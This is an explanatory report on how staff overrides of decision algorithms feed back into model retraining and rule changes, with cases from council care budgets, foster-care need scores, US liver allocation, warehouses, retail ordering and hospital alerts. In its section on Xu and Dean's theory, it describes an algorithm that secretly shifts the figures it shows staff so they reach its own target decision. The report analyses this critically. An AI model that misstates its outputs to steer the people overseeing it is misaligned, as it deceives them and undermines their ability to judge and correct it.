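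If the amount of care rises smoothly with the score, the swings may die down. Suppose each point on the score brings enough care to lower the risk by half a point. Successive versions of the model give 40%, 20%, 30% and 25%, and eventually settle near 27%. That forecast is accurate for people who get the care that goes with a score of 27%, but it is a poor guide to their risk without care, which the council needs to know before deciding how much care to give.

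An override helps here if the council records it. A worker who continues a client's care despite a score of 20% breaks the cycle for that client, and if she notes her reason, the developers can learn that the low score depended on the care. They also need a record of how much care each person got, because a refit that uses only the form answers and the outcome will mix people who got care with people who didn't.

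### Foster payments and the corruption of need scores

So far, we have assumed that the facts entered about each case are accurate. When staff edit those facts, retraining goes wrong even if the labels are perfect.

Caseworkers raised scores on CANS, the assessment of foster children's needs, to try to protect foster parents' payments, but the algorithm also uses the answers to choose the child's mental-health services and set the level of foster home on a scale from 1 to 5. For *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, a researcher observed 80 meetings at a child-welfare agency in Wisconsin and interviewed 20 of its staff. The designers of CANS meant its 104 items to help people discuss a child's needs, and the state later used the answers to make all three decisions.

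Because the three are tied together, an edit made for one purpose also changes the other two. A caseworker who exaggerates a child's problems to raise a low payment also sends the child to therapy that the child may not need and the agency must pay for. The agency's data specialists described cases in which the payment kept rising over time, although policymakers had expected better care to reduce needs and costs.

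The payment formula gives people a reason to exaggerate. Staff repeat the assessment every six months, and the payment falls if the child has improved. One supervisor complained that devoted foster parents got half the rate of others who put in no effort. Raising the score corrects that unfairness, but the score then no longer shows that the child was getting better.

Some edits make the data reflect a child's needs more accurately while misstating the child's recent behaviour. CANS covers behaviour in the previous 30 days, and a consultant described a child who had a severe crisis every year around the holidays, when a foster parent had to stop work to provide full-time care. Staff raised the child's scores in advance. A designer who knew this could add a question about predictable crises, but the file shows only bad scores in a month when no crisis had happened yet.

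Staff also lower scores when the algorithm recommends a residential centre that has no free place, so that it recommends a group home or foster home instead. A low score can therefore mean that the child is healthy or that the centre was full. Because staff distort the scores in both directions for different reasons, a developer can't repair the data by subtracting a fixed amount.

Suppose developers used these records to predict which foster placements would break down. Some children would have high scores despite doing well, because their caseworkers had inflated the scores to keep a good placement going. Others would have low scores but be struggling in homes that couldn't cope with them. The new model would learn to give the scores too little weight, so it would allocate too little help to children whose high scores were accurate.

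More accurate scoring by staff wouldn't be enough to fix this while the payment depends on the score. The agency could decide foster parents' payments separately, or let staff override the payment openly and leave the child's scores alone. Either change would give the next model more accurate data. Overrides would also show how often the standard payment was too low to keep a placement.

### A model that learns how staff depart from it

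An agency could also use override records to keep staff disagreement from changing decisions. In *Decision-aid or Controller?*, Xu and Dean (2023) study an algorithm that learns how a person responds to its recommendations, then adjusts them so that the person makes the decision it was designed to produce. Their work is mathematical theory and doesn't describe a system in use.

In one example, a loan manager tends to underrate high chances of repayment. If the algorithm estimates an 80% chance and shows that figure, the manager will act as though it were 67%. The algorithm therefore shows 94%, which the manager treats as 80%. In another example, a judge is more lenient towards women. The algorithm recommends 0.64 for a man and 0.27 for a woman, on a scale where higher is more favourable, so that the judge's final decision is 0.4 for both.

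The algorithm first uses past cases to estimate how the person's decision depends on the facts and the recommendation. It then uses that estimate to find the recommendation that will produce its target decision. Xu and Dean prove that, under fairly general assumptions, past cases are enough to make the estimate even if every earlier recommendation was honest.

An ordinary override file contains much of what the first step needs. In the invented council, the award is three-quarters of the model's figure plus a quarter of the worker's 19. If the council wanted to hold awards at 12 hours, the model could solve

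0.75 × figure shown + 0.25 × 19 = 12

and show about 9.7 hours. Workers would push the figure up as usual, and the awards would average exactly what the council had intended. The override rate would look healthy throughout.

The case for steering is stronger when staff have a known bias. Few people would object to offsetting a loan manager's favouritism towards applicants of one race, although they might prefer the lender to confront the manager. But Xu and Dean's model assumes that the algorithm can identify the ideal decision and that the person has no relevant information beyond the algorithm's data. If an algorithm treated the extra hours for Mrs Allen's nights as her worker's habit, it would cancel that correction along with any bias.

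Steering would also mislead anyone who later analysed the records, unless the system stored both the model's real estimate of 12 and the 9.7 that the worker saw. With only the number shown to the worker, an analyst would misjudge the size of every disagreement.

Secretly offsetting staff's judgement might not work for long, because staff can notice. Xu and Dean also analyse a person who knows that the algorithm biases its advice and adjusts for it. They prove that the person can then no longer believe an exact figure, and that in equilibrium the algorithm can communicate only a range that contains its ideal decision. Mrs Allen's worker might learn only that the model's ideal figure is between 10 and 16 hours, and would choose within that range herself. The agency could therefore lose most of the precision it had bought the model for.

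### What the EU's AI Act requires

Separate articles of the European Union's AI Act address overrides and feedback loops in "high-risk" systems. This category includes many systems used in employment and those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services.

Article 14, on human oversight, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can, as appropriate and proportionate, decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output. These people must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output. A tool that no official could override would be hard to reconcile with this. It is less clear how the article applies when officials can override a tool but never do, like most Polish job counsellors under profiling, because it concerns what the system's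 design enables people to do.

Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, applies to high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go into service. Developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence the inputs for future operation, and must address any such feedback loops with suitable measures. This clearly covers a model that updates itself on each day's decisions. It applies less clearly to a model that a council's analysts refit once a year, although the illustration and the hospital simulations suggest that yearly refits can also carry errors forward.

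Neither article is in force for these systems yet. The requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. The law firm Cooley dates the regulation to 24 July 2026, and it took effect on 27 July. Stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment and education, now have until 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The trade association Leaseurope gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for high-risk AI built into products.

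Article 14 protects the power to override a result, and Article 15 guards against a model learning from its own biased outputs, but neither requires an agency to keep the worker's original figure. Without that figure, an agency can comply with Article 14 and still be unable to tell how much of its training data came from its staff and how much from the model.

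## Donor livers: exception requests that led to new rules

When a transplant team in the United States thinks a patient needs a liver more urgently than a formula indicates, it can ask a review board for a higher score. A national database records the request, the board's decision and what later happened to the patient, which is the kind of record the EU's AI Act doesn't require. These requests have led to several rule changes since 2002, although the formula for adults is based more on data about waiting-list deaths than on the requests.

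### One patient, two formulas

The Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD) formula predicts a patient's risk of dying within 90 days while waiting for a transplant, on a scale from 6 to 40. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the national rules, adopted it in 2002. MELD ranks patients aged 12 and over, and those with higher scores generally get offers first.

The original version used three blood tests. Creatinine is a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, bilirubin is a pigment that a healthy liver clears, and INR measures how slowly the blood clots. *Comparison of Postoperative MELD‐Based Scores in Predicting Mortality After Liver Transplantation* gives the formula, in which ln is the natural logarithm:

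MELD = 9.57 ln(creatinine) + 3.78 ln(bilirubin) + 11.20 ln(INR) + 6.43

The OPTN added sodium in 2016. The current version, MELD 3.0, took effect in July 2023 and also uses sex and albumin, a protein that the liver makes. Cafarella (2022), in *Improving Liver Allocation*, sets it out:

MELD 3.0 = 1.33 (if female) + 4.56 ln(bilirubin) + 0.82 (137 − sodium) − 0.24 (137 − sodium) ln(bilirubin) + 9.09 ln(INR) + 11.14 ln(creatinine) + 1.85 (3.5 − albumin) − 1.83 (3.5 − albumin) ln(creatinine) + 6

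Both versions treat creatinine, bilirubin and INR values below 1 as 1. The original capped creatinine at 4 mg/dL and the current version caps it at 3. Ms Reed, an invented patient, would score as follows:

| Ms Reed's result | Points, original | Points, MELD 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Creatinine 1.2 mg/dL | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Bilirubin 3.0 mg/dL | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| INR 1.5 | 4.5 | 3.7 |
| Sodium 133 mmol/L | – | 3.3 |
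| Albumin 2.8 g/dL | – | 1.3 |
| Female | – | 1.3 |
| Combined terms | – | −1.3 |
| Constant | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| **Score** | **17** | **21** |

Most of the rise in Ms Reed's score comes from sodium, since the 2016 version would already have given her 20. A man with the same results would score 20 under the 2016 and 2023 versions. The extra points for women offset a bias in the creatinine test. Women tend to have less muscle and so less creatinine for the same kidney function, which had lowered their scores by 1 to 2.4 points. The new formula rescores everybody, so a higher score helps Ms Reed only if it rises more than other people's.

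### How a patient moves up

Some patients are in more danger than their blood tests suggest. *Impact of MELD Allocation System on Waiting List and Early Post-Liver Transplant Mortality* gives two examples. In refractory ascites, fluid keeps collecting in the abdomen despite treatment, and the danger comes from complications of high pressure in the liver's veins. In hepatocellular carcinoma, the most common liver cancer, the main danger is that the tumour will progress, even if the liver still works well.

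The transplant team can then request an exception. Prentice (2017), in *Proposal to Establish a National Liver Review Board*, describes the process that the OPTN adopted for 2019:

1. The team submits a form giving the diagnosis and supporting facts.
2. If the patient meets the published criteria for a listed diagnosis and the team accepts the standard score, the computer approves the request.
3. Otherwise, five randomly chosen reviewers from a specialist board vote, and at least four must agree.
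4. If they refuse, the team can appeal to the same five, then to a nine-member panel, and finally to the OPTN's liver committee.
5. An approved score replaces the calculated one in the ranking. The team must renew it every 90 days.

Suppose Mr Cole has a small liver cancer and a calculated score of 10. Under the 2019 rules, an adult who meets the standard cancer criteria waits six months at the calculated score, then gets a score three points below the local median at transplant. If that median is 28, Mr Cole goes from 10 to 25 and passes Ms Reed, whose score is 21. Her condition hasn't changed, and the people who approved his request didn't have to consider her.

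From February 2016, hospitals could also override a board's refusal with a button in the software. The liver committee then reviewed whether the override was justified and could refer the hospital to a professional standards committee. Only one hospital ever used the button intentionally, and the plan for the national board removed it. The low use doesn't show that hospitals agreed with the boards, because hospitals could already register a very urgent patient in Status 1A, the top-priority category, and have the committee review it afterwards.

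### What happened to everyone else

Exceptions became a common way to get a liver. Foutz (2022), in *National Liver Review Board Two Year Post-Acuity Implementation Report*, found that 32% of adults who received a deceased donor's liver between May 2017 and May 2019 had an exception, mostly for liver cancer.

At that time, eleven regional boards decided the requests, and most regions had their own criteria. In the year to June 2015, the boards approved 88.4% of requests on average, ranging from 75.8% to 93.5% by region. The share of recipients with an exception ranged from 29% to 61%. *Fair is fair* cites a study of nearly 79,000 patients, which found that the regions with the least scarcity had the largest shares of waiting patients with exception points, although doctors might be expected to seek more exceptions where livers were scarcer.

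Many standard exceptions started at 22 points and rose automatically every three months, a rule known as the "MELD elevator". Each rise was meant to match a 10% increase in the risk of death. As exception patients' scores rose, other patients needed higher scores to compete, which gave their doctors more reason to request exceptions too. By 2015 the median score at transplant was 28 nationally and 35 in one region.

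Foutz's figures show that patients with similar scores differed in urgency depending on how they got the score, although a score is supposed to reflect the same urgency for everyone. Among patients with scores of 29–32 in 2017–2019, those without an exception died or became too sick for a transplant at a rate of 111 per 100 person-years of waiting, compared with 22 for those with a cancer exception. (Twelve people who each wait a month make one person-year.)

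It is harder to tell who missed out on a liver as a result. In that score range, patients without exceptions received transplants more than three times as fast as patients with them, possibly because exception patients mostly reached such high scores in regions where livers went to people with even higher scores.

Research on heart transplants gives a better idea of how many people an exception can affect. Heart patients can move up the waiting list before a board has seen their request. In *High Rate of Transplantation Before Review of Status Exception Requests* (2026), 174 of 913 patients whose requests boards later denied had received a heart before the boards got the forms. An earlier version of the study, *High Rate of Transplantation Prior to Review of Status Exception Requests* (2025), counted 115 such patients, who bypassed more than 7,000 other potential recipients. Only 115 hearts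 were involved, so most of those bypassed would not have received one anyway.

### Turning repeated requests into rules

The liver committee hears the final appeals and also drafts the allocation rules. It periodically reviews exception requests to see whether it should revise the score or give reviewers new guidance.

The OPTN wrote standard criteria for recurring conditions. By December 2025, patients with any of nine diagnoses could qualify for automatic approval, according to UPMC's *Denied Candidates for MELD Score Exception Requests for Hepatocellular Carcinoma* (2026). Regional chairs had been approving by hand more than 1,000 requests a year that already met published criteria. After the reform, the share of renewals approved automatically rose from 26% to 69%.

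New forms also improved the records. Under the regional boards, 40% of initial requests gave the diagnosis as "other", partly because teams had to file many unusual cancer cases that way. The share fell to 21% once teams could select the actual diagnosis.

The rules for liver cancer needed more correction because it accounted for most exceptions. A cap stopped exception scores from rising above 34 points, which addressed a problem the exception rules had created. A six-month delay before patients received exception points was based on how tumours behave, and it reduced the risk of giving livers too quickly to patients with aggressive tumours.

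In May 2019 the OPTN replaced the regional boards with a national one and the elevator with the fixed gap below the median. Patients who receive a score below the median can't push the median up, so the fixed gap also weakened the feedback loop. The committee had simulated gaps of one to five points and chose three partly because it was close to existing practice. Atlantic Canada made a similar change for patients with liver cancer. *Median Meld at Transplant Minus 3 Reduces the Mortality of Non-Hepatocellular Carcinoma Patients* reports lower mortality among patients without liver cancer after the change, though it compares two periods at a single centre.

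Foutz compared two years under the regional boards with two years under the national one:

| Measure | 2017–19 | 2020–22 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial requests approved | 88% | 81% |
| Adult recipients with no exception | 68% | 82% |
| Transplants per 100 person-years, no exception | 49 | 71 |
| Transplants per 100 person-years, cancer exception | 70 | 57 |
| Deaths or removals as too sick per 100 person-years, no exception | 17.5 | 18.4 |
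| Deaths or removals as too sick per 100 person-years, cancer exception | 17.9 | 17.3 |

A larger share of livers went to patients without exceptions, but those patients' death rate didn't fall. The pandemic and new rules on how far livers could travel overlapped with almost all of the second period, so the comparison can't isolate the board's effect. Regions became only slightly more alike, with the gap between the highest and lowest regional shares of recipients without exceptions narrowing from about 14 percentage points to 10.5.

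The stricter board may have refused some people who needed help. Among patients whose initial request it denied, deaths and removals rose from 10 to 20 per 100 person-years, but the difference was not statistically significant. UPMC reports more reassuring evidence on 4,179 liver-cancer requests from 2022–2024 that fell outside the automatic criteria. Reviewers approved 84% of them, and the patients they refused had nearly three times the level of a protein associated with aggressive tumours. Scott Biggins, a co-author who chairs the liver committee, takes this as evidence that human review still works for complicated cases. The comparison suggests that reviewers turned down the riskier cancers, but it doesn't cover what happened to the patients afterwards.

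### Children's exceptions and adults' deaths

The clearest case of exceptions changing a formula concerns PELD, the score used for children under 12. Almost two-thirds of those on the waiting list had an exception. The most common reason was growth failure, which PELD counted only if a child fell below a fixed cut-off. A child just above the cut-off could miss out on six or seven points.

The OPTN introduced a revised PELD alongside MELD 3.0 that counts growth on a continuous scale. It also changed Status 1B, a high-priority category for children. Teams had most often requested exceptions to the Status 1B rules because a child with chronic liver disease scored below 25, so the OPTN dropped that threshold.

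The developers of MELD 3.0 fitted it to the survival of adults who joined the waiting list between 2016 and 2018, excluding everyone listed with an exception. Overrides therefore couldn't become training labels in the way that Mrs Allen's 18 hours did.

| Change | Evidence from exceptions | Evidence from deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Sodium added, 2016 | Not a stated reason | Low sodium predicted death |
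| National board, 2019 | Approval rates varied by region | Not a stated reason |
| Exception scores tied to the median, 2019 | The elevator inflated scores | Patients without exceptions died more often |
| Children's score, 2023 | Most children needed an exception | The old score underestimated deaths by up to 17% |
| Status 1B threshold dropped, 2023 | It caused the most exceptions | Not a stated reason |
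| MELD 3.0, 2023 | None, as developers excluded these patients | The old score understated women's risk |

The committee learned what to fix in the rules for children from exception requests, and survival data helped confirm it. *MELD 3.0 and PELD-CR 12 Month Monitoring Report* (Plasencia, 2025) found fewer Status 1B requests outside the standard criteria in the first year, so the new rules may have reduced paperwork. It found no significant change in transplant or death rates among children under 12.

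### Whether MELD 3.0 helped women

In the developers' test data, MELD 3.0 was only slightly more accurate overall than the 2016 version. Of 514 patients who died, it moved 62 into a higher score band and 17 into a lower one. Its main purpose was to treat women more fairly.

Women's access to transplants improved at first. An early analysis by SRTR, the national registry of transplant recipients, found that women's transplant rate rose from 92 to 106 per 100 person-years, while men's stayed at 102. Plasencia found that the share of women leaving the list because they received a liver from a deceased donor rose from 59.5% to 65.8%.

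The improvement may not have lasted. *Sex and body size disparities under MELD 3.0* (Tanaka, Shane and Lai, 2025) followed 60,159 patients until September 2024. When the score took effect, women's odds of a transplant relative to men's rose by 36%. That gain had shrunk to 18% after three months and disappeared by the end of the study. Adjusting for height eliminated the difference between the sexes. Some donor livers are too large for a small patient, however many points the patient has. The score's developers had considered height but chose sex because its effect was larger and more consistent.

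The evidence on survival is mixed. A study led by Allison Kwong, who helped develop MELD 3.0, found that the share of women who died or became too sick for a transplant within 90 days fell from 14.4% to 9.1%, Hep reports. More livers also became available in that period. Plasencia found no significant change in deaths and removals among patients aged 12 and over.

Di Napoli, Nydam and colleagues (2026), in *Sex-based survival disparities persist in liver transplantation*, conclude that the new score did not close the gap. They estimate that women's chance of surviving 180 days on the list fell from 92.9% to 92.3%, and men's from 93.9% to 92.8%. By these estimates the gap halved, but only because men's survival fell further, and the margins of error are wide enough that the gap may not have changed.

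### Why corrections reached the rules, and what they cost

The OPTN records deaths for everyone on the waiting list, including people whose exception requests a board refused. This gives it a measure of success that a council setting care budgets lacks, and some evidence about the results of both approvals and refusals. Selective labels remain a problem, because nobody can observe how long a transplanted patient would have lived without the new liver.

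Published criteria also made it clear which requests fell outside the rules and why. Most importantly, the committee that saw those requests could propose new rules to the OPTN's board of directors. A central office for difficult cases, such as the one Australia plans for aged care, would need a similar link to whoever maintains the algorithm. The OPTN committee has continued this work, proposing in OPTN (2025) to accept another type of ultrasound scan as proof of liver cancer.

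This route favours patients whose hospitals apply often and persistently. Cafarella acknowledges that some hospitals may be more willing than others to seek top-priority exceptions. The national board approved 56% of the new requests that hospitals filed after it had refused an earlier one. Exceptions also help men more than women, because liver cancer is more common in men. Even if each cancer exception is justified, together they could move livers away from women.

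The corrections were slow as well. The OPTN's directors asked for a plan for a national board in November 2013, and the board started work five and a half years later. Researchers had described the creatinine bias against women by 2007, sixteen years before MELD 3.0 took effect. The children's score did not change from 2002 to 2023, and until then a child just above the growth cut-off depended on a hospital willing to request an exception.

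## Warehouses, shops and hospital alerts: overrides used to repair the algorithm

The liver-allocation rules took years to change. Some firms and hospitals have corrected their software much faster by studying how staff override it, partly because they can quickly check whether a correction worked. A warehouse can time its packers, and a hospital can check a complaint about an alert against the patient's records the same day.

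### Packers who wanted a bigger box

In the warehouses of Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, an algorithm designed to minimise wasted space tells packers which box to use for each order and in what sequence to pack the items. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages. According to Imdahl's summary in *Human-AI Interaction in Supply Chain Decision-Making* (2023), packers who switched boxes chose a larger one about three-quarters of the time, and switching added about 50% to packing time.

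Sun and colleagues describe two reasons packers depart from the algorithm's instructions. Sometimes packers have information the algorithm lacks and find a better solution. For example, a packer may see that a coat will fold into a smaller box. In other cases the instructions are too complex, and packers can't or won't follow them exactly. Eleven oddly shaped items may fit a small box in theory, but a packer who has failed twice to fit them in will use a bigger one.

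The researchers designed a new version of the algorithm around the switches to larger boxes:

1. The original algorithm chooses a box.
2. A machine-learning model predicts whether the packer is likely to switch to a larger one.
3. If so, the software prescribes a larger box from the start. Otherwise it keeps the original choice.

Alibaba then randomly assigned orders to the new algorithm or the original one. For packages where the model predicted a switch, packers moved to a larger box 29.5% of the time under the original algorithm and 23.8% under the new one. Average packing time for these packages fell by 4.5%. Miller (2020) reports in *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* that the change could save Alibaba more than $2.6 million a year, because the time saved is worth more than the extra cardboard.

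The predictions were imprecise. Under the original algorithm, packers did not switch to a larger box for about 70% of the packages the model flagged, so the new algorithm probably gave many orders a bigger box than they needed. If a switch adds 50% to packing time, cutting the switching rate from 29.5% to 23.8% would save only about 2.5%. The rest of the time saved may have come from orders that packers would have squeezed into the smaller box but could pack faster in a larger one.

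Sun and colleagues therefore stopped the algorithm from giving some instructions that packers were likely to abandon, but didn't improve its method for filling a small box. To use what packers know about folding coats, the designers would have to record which items fold.

### Shop managers who ordered early

Supermarket managers' adjustments revealed costs that the ordering software had left out. In *Ordering behavior in retail stores and implications for automated replenishment*, Van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues (2007) studied 19,417 combinations of item and store across five stores in one chain. The software suggested each stock order, but managers could change it, and they regularly moved orders from busy days to quieter ones.

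Suppose the system orders 200 cases for Tuesday and 500 for Friday, but the staff can comfortably shelve only 350 a day. If a manager moves 150 cases from Friday to Tuesday, 350 arrive on each day. Nobody has to work late on Friday, and the shelves are fuller in the meantime. But the shop holds those 150 cases for three more days, so a system that counts only the cost of holding stock would score the change as a mistake.

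Van Donselaar and colleagues concluded that managers were taking account of the cost of handling goods in the store and the extra sales from having items in stock, both of which the system ignored. They used regression to estimate how the tendency to order early depended on a product's characteristics, including case size relative to average demand, available shelf space and how uncertain demand was. They then used the results to adjust the system's suggested orders automatically.

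In their test, this rule spread the work more evenly than the managers had, with similar average stock. A rule copied from managers can outperform them if they respond to the right things but inconsistently, because fitting a rule to many decisions averages out the inconsistency. The journal version of *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores* (2010) bases the method on management coefficients, an older theory of this kind.

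Ten Hagen (2022), in *Order Advancement in a Multi-Item Two-Echelon System*, calculated that a large Dutch retail chain could use the same approach to halve the capacity shortage at its distribution centre, sending some deliveries early without causing major problems in its stores.

But managers can be consistently wrong. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) reports a field experiment in which store managers kept postponing orders that the system recommended and rushed to order when it recommended nothing. A rule fitted to their decisions would reproduce the delays. Van Donselaar and colleagues had better reason to copy managers, because they could name the costs missing from the algorithm and measure the effects on workload and stock.

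### Car-parts buyers and products with no history

A US car parts retailer built a tool that flagged underperforming products for removal from particular stores. It forecast demand from local car registrations, the weather and each product's history. The company's buyers rejected more than half of its choices and kept those products.

Two business-school professors, Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha, tested whether the buyers made better decisions than the algorithm. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) describes their 12-month experiment, which covered more than 30,000 products. The retailer followed the buyers' overrides in some stores and ignored them in a random selection of others. This design avoids the selective labels problem because one store could stock a part that another had removed, and the researchers could see the profit in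 both.

Stores that followed the overrides were 5.77% less profitable. Overrides raised profit by more than 23% for new products whose sales were still growing, but lowered it for mature and declining products, which made up most of the range.

The tool had no sales record for new products, but the buyers could ask suppliers about demand. While a car is under warranty, its owner usually gets parts through a dealer, who buys them from the original manufacturer. Manufacturers therefore see early demand for a part before the retailer does, and buyers told the researchers that they often discussed such information with them.

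If new products bring in a tenth of the retailer's profit, letting buyers override the tool only for those products would raise total profit by about 2.3% compared with ignoring every override. The retailer could have missed such a gain by banning all overrides on the basis of the average result. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* found a similar pattern in forecasting at another large retailer. Managers' overrides helped when historical data were limited or conditions uncertain, but could do harm when managers were under pressure from stakeholders or had the wrong incentives.

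Imdahl and two co-authors developed a way to decide order by order which recommendations a planner should review. Planners in their study adjusted 3.5% of recommended orders, and about 40% of the adjustments were improvements. Their method sends an order to a planner only if

q × p > (1 − q) × s + c

where q is the predicted chance that the planner will improve the order, p is the value of an improvement, s is the cost when there is none, and c is the cost of the planner's time. If p is $100, s is $1 and c is $2, the planner should see any order with a q above about 3%.

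With this method, software could process more than 70% of orders without a planner. Planners adjusted 5.9% of the rest, and 47% of those adjustments were improvements. By these figures, the method would cut unhelpful adjustments from 21 per 1,000 orders to about 9, but it would also cut useful ones from 14 to about 8. The firm would stop learning what planners would have done with the automated orders, unless it kept sending planners a random sample of them.

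### Amazon's plan to enforce the recommendation

Amazon has tested software that rechecks warehouse staffing every few minutes and recommends moving workers to busier areas. Managers have been overriding, disabling or working around it, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026), which relays a Business Insider report on internal documents and messages. Some managers said the software recommended staffing cuts after a brief slowdown, took workers away from urgent areas, or caused packages to circulate without being processed. Engineers could check such specific complaints, but one planning document said, "Hard enforcement is the end goal for 2026."

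IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a fuller Chinese account of the same report, quotes an internal argument that Amazon can't truly measure the algorithm's accuracy unless managers have to follow its recommendations. Rejected recommendations are hard to judge because of selective labels, since Amazon never sees what following them would have achieved. But enforcing every recommendation would hide what the managers could have achieved. Amazon could instead enforce the recommendations on randomly chosen shifts, much as the car-parts retailer did with its stores.

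According to the documents, some sites also edited time records to hide hours. Editing these inputs would undermine either kind of test, because the records would no longer show where people had worked.

Amazon disputes the report's premise. It says it is piloting the software at a few US sites, that managers still make the final staffing decisions, and that it will use test results and employees' feedback to refine the system before any wider launch.

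### Angry comments about hospital alerts

Hospital software often displays an alert, such as one recommending a drug, when a patient's record meets certain conditions. Clinicians can override the alert by dismissing it, and can often type a reason. These alerts recommend actions rather than allocate budgets, but the reasons for dismissing them can reveal faults in the software, much as overrides of budget algorithms can.

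At Partners HealthCare in Boston, a student reviewing overrides of alerts noticed by chance that some of the reasons given sounded furious. *Cranky comments* (Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) investigated whether such comments indicated real faults in the alert rules. Between May 2015 and March 2017, 282 rules triggered alerts, and 120 of them received at least 10 comments each, 36,369 in all. The researchers sampled up to 50 comments per rule, 4,868 in total, and checked them against patients' charts and the rules' logic.

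The researchers classified 62 rules as broken, meaning that an alert had appeared at least once when it shouldn't have under the rule's stated logic. Another 13 worked as written but didn't take into account something important in the patient's chart. Together these made up 27% of all the rules in use. Because a single error counted, some of the 62 may have worked most of the time. But they didn't examine the 162 rules with fewer than 10 comments, and those rules may have had faults too.

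Three examples show how a short complaint could lead to a repair:

| Comment | Fault | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| "Inappropriate warning as K is 4.3" | A low-potassium warning also appeared when the laboratory had entered a word instead of a number | The rule now requires a number below 3.0, and alerts fell from 977 to 474 a week |
| "On carvedilol!!!!!!!" | A rule recommending beta blockers didn't recognise carvedilol, which the software put in a different drug class | The maintenance team added the missing class |
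| "cyclosporine is eye drops!" | A reminder to test blood levels of cyclosporine also appeared for patients using it as eye drops, who don't need the test | The rule now excludes eye drops, with no significant fall in alerts |

Aaron and colleagues also tried to find faulty rules without reading every comment. When they ranked rules by the share of alerts that received a comment, 8 of the top 20 were faulty, fewer than the roughly 12 expected by chance. Ranking them by how often the comments contained words or punctuation that suggested irritation found 16, and a classifier trained on hand-labelled comments found 17.

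The content of clinicians' comments was therefore much more useful than their frequency. The classifier found one more faulty rule than the word list but took a lot of extra work. Partners chose the word list and began sending its maintenance team a daily email of all new comments, with the cranky ones highlighted.

### Reading the comments every day

Mass General Brigham (formerly Partners) and Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville later made this kind of review routine. *Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement* (Rubins, McCoy and colleagues, 2022) reports that clinicians left 623,270 override comments between January 2019 and June 2022. Clinicians also left 2,639 comments by clicking a smiling, neutral or frowning face on an alert and typing feedback, which went immediately to the maintenance team.

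The fastest repair involved an alert about antidepressants that can interact dangerously with anaesthetics. Someone had set it to appear for every adult to make it easier to screenshot, and this version went live by mistake. Complaints arrived within minutes of clinics opening, and the team fixed the alert within four hours. By then it had appeared in 2,042 patient encounters, whereas the corrected version appears in one or two a day.

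In another case, a clinician objected that a heart-surgery patient had "already received beta blocker". The team found that the alert's list of beta blockers omitted carvedilol, and adding it cut alerts by 97%. The earlier Partners rule had missed the same drug, so a team that corrects one list should check the others.

Some complaints led to changes in what an alert displayed or where it appeared. Clinicians who received alerts about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, didn't understand what had triggered them, so the maintenance team added the patient's risk factors and test results to the message. The alerts appeared just as often, but clinicians reportedly found them better. Doctors at a small hospital were getting alerts to assign each patient to a "primary team", but the hospital had no such teams, so the maintenance team turned the alert off there.

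A rule that works at first can also break later. *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) found that similar faults recurred across organisations, often after changes to medical codes or software upgrades. This is a good reason to keep reading comments after a rule has passed its first tests.

At Mass General Brigham, the team spends about an hour each working day reviewing override comments and another half hour on closer investigation. That is roughly eight seconds per comment. Many comments don't report faults. Some clinicians typed their passwords by mistake, and others left messages for colleagues who would never see them, such as a note that a patient's implant was safe for an MRI scan.

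Rubins and colleagues try to tell everyone who uses the feedback link what they found, and say that clinicians are often grateful. These replies may encourage clinicians to keep commenting. In Allegheny, some child-protection screeners stopped giving feedback after getting dismissive replies.

Override counts alone would often mislead the people maintaining a rule. Clinicians overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts about blood pressure in kidney disease, according to *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, but in 283 of those cases they said they would repeat the measurement. They were checking the alert's input before deciding what to do. At the Mayo Clinic, Al Wahsh and colleagues found that 11 of about 1,500 alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides. An expert panel attributed four of the most overridden alerts to regulatory requirements, so the hospital couldn't drop them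 just because staff ignored them.

### Software that finds patterns in the reasons

Vanderbilt researchers have also applied machine learning to records of which alerts clinicians dismiss, to suggest extra conditions for the rules that trigger them. *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support* explains that a cholesterol-screening alert might exclude patients in hospice care, who are unlikely to benefit from screening. Alibaba's researchers also predicted when people would depart from the software's advice, but with the Vanderbilt method an expert can read each suggested condition and reject it if it is medically wrong.

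VUMC's *AI aids efforts to cut nuisance alerts for health care teams* (2024) adds that some dismissals revealed problems with workflow, training or staffing. Removing an alert that nurses ignore because they are short-staffed would lower the override rate without fixing the staff shortage.

Language models can help summarise free-text override comments. In *Why do users override alerts?* (2024), Liu, McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4, which OpenAI has since superseded, to group and summarise 3,919 comments on eight Vanderbilt alerts. Two doctors independently summarised the same comments. Five experts then rated all the summaries from 1 to 5 without knowing who or what had written them.

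The experts rated GPT-4's summaries as more complete than the doctors' (3.4 on average against 2.7) and equally accurate (4.5). They found nothing invented in GPT-4's summaries. Many comments on an alert about preventing blood clots said the patient was "ambulatory", meaning able to walk. GPT-4 grouped these comments correctly, while one doctor left them out and the other took the word to mean an outpatient clinic.

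Summaries can also lose the detail needed for a repair. GPT-4 produced one category called "specific medical circumstances", which is too vague to be much use to a designer. One doctor was more specific, noting that an alert's time check for a blood test was inaccurate. Asking the model for example comments under each heading, as the original prompt did, would help.

Liu and colleagues estimated that summarising a year's comments on 195 alerts would cost only $8.17 at late-2023 prices, but they didn't test whether the summaries led anyone to improve an alert.

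### What a council could copy

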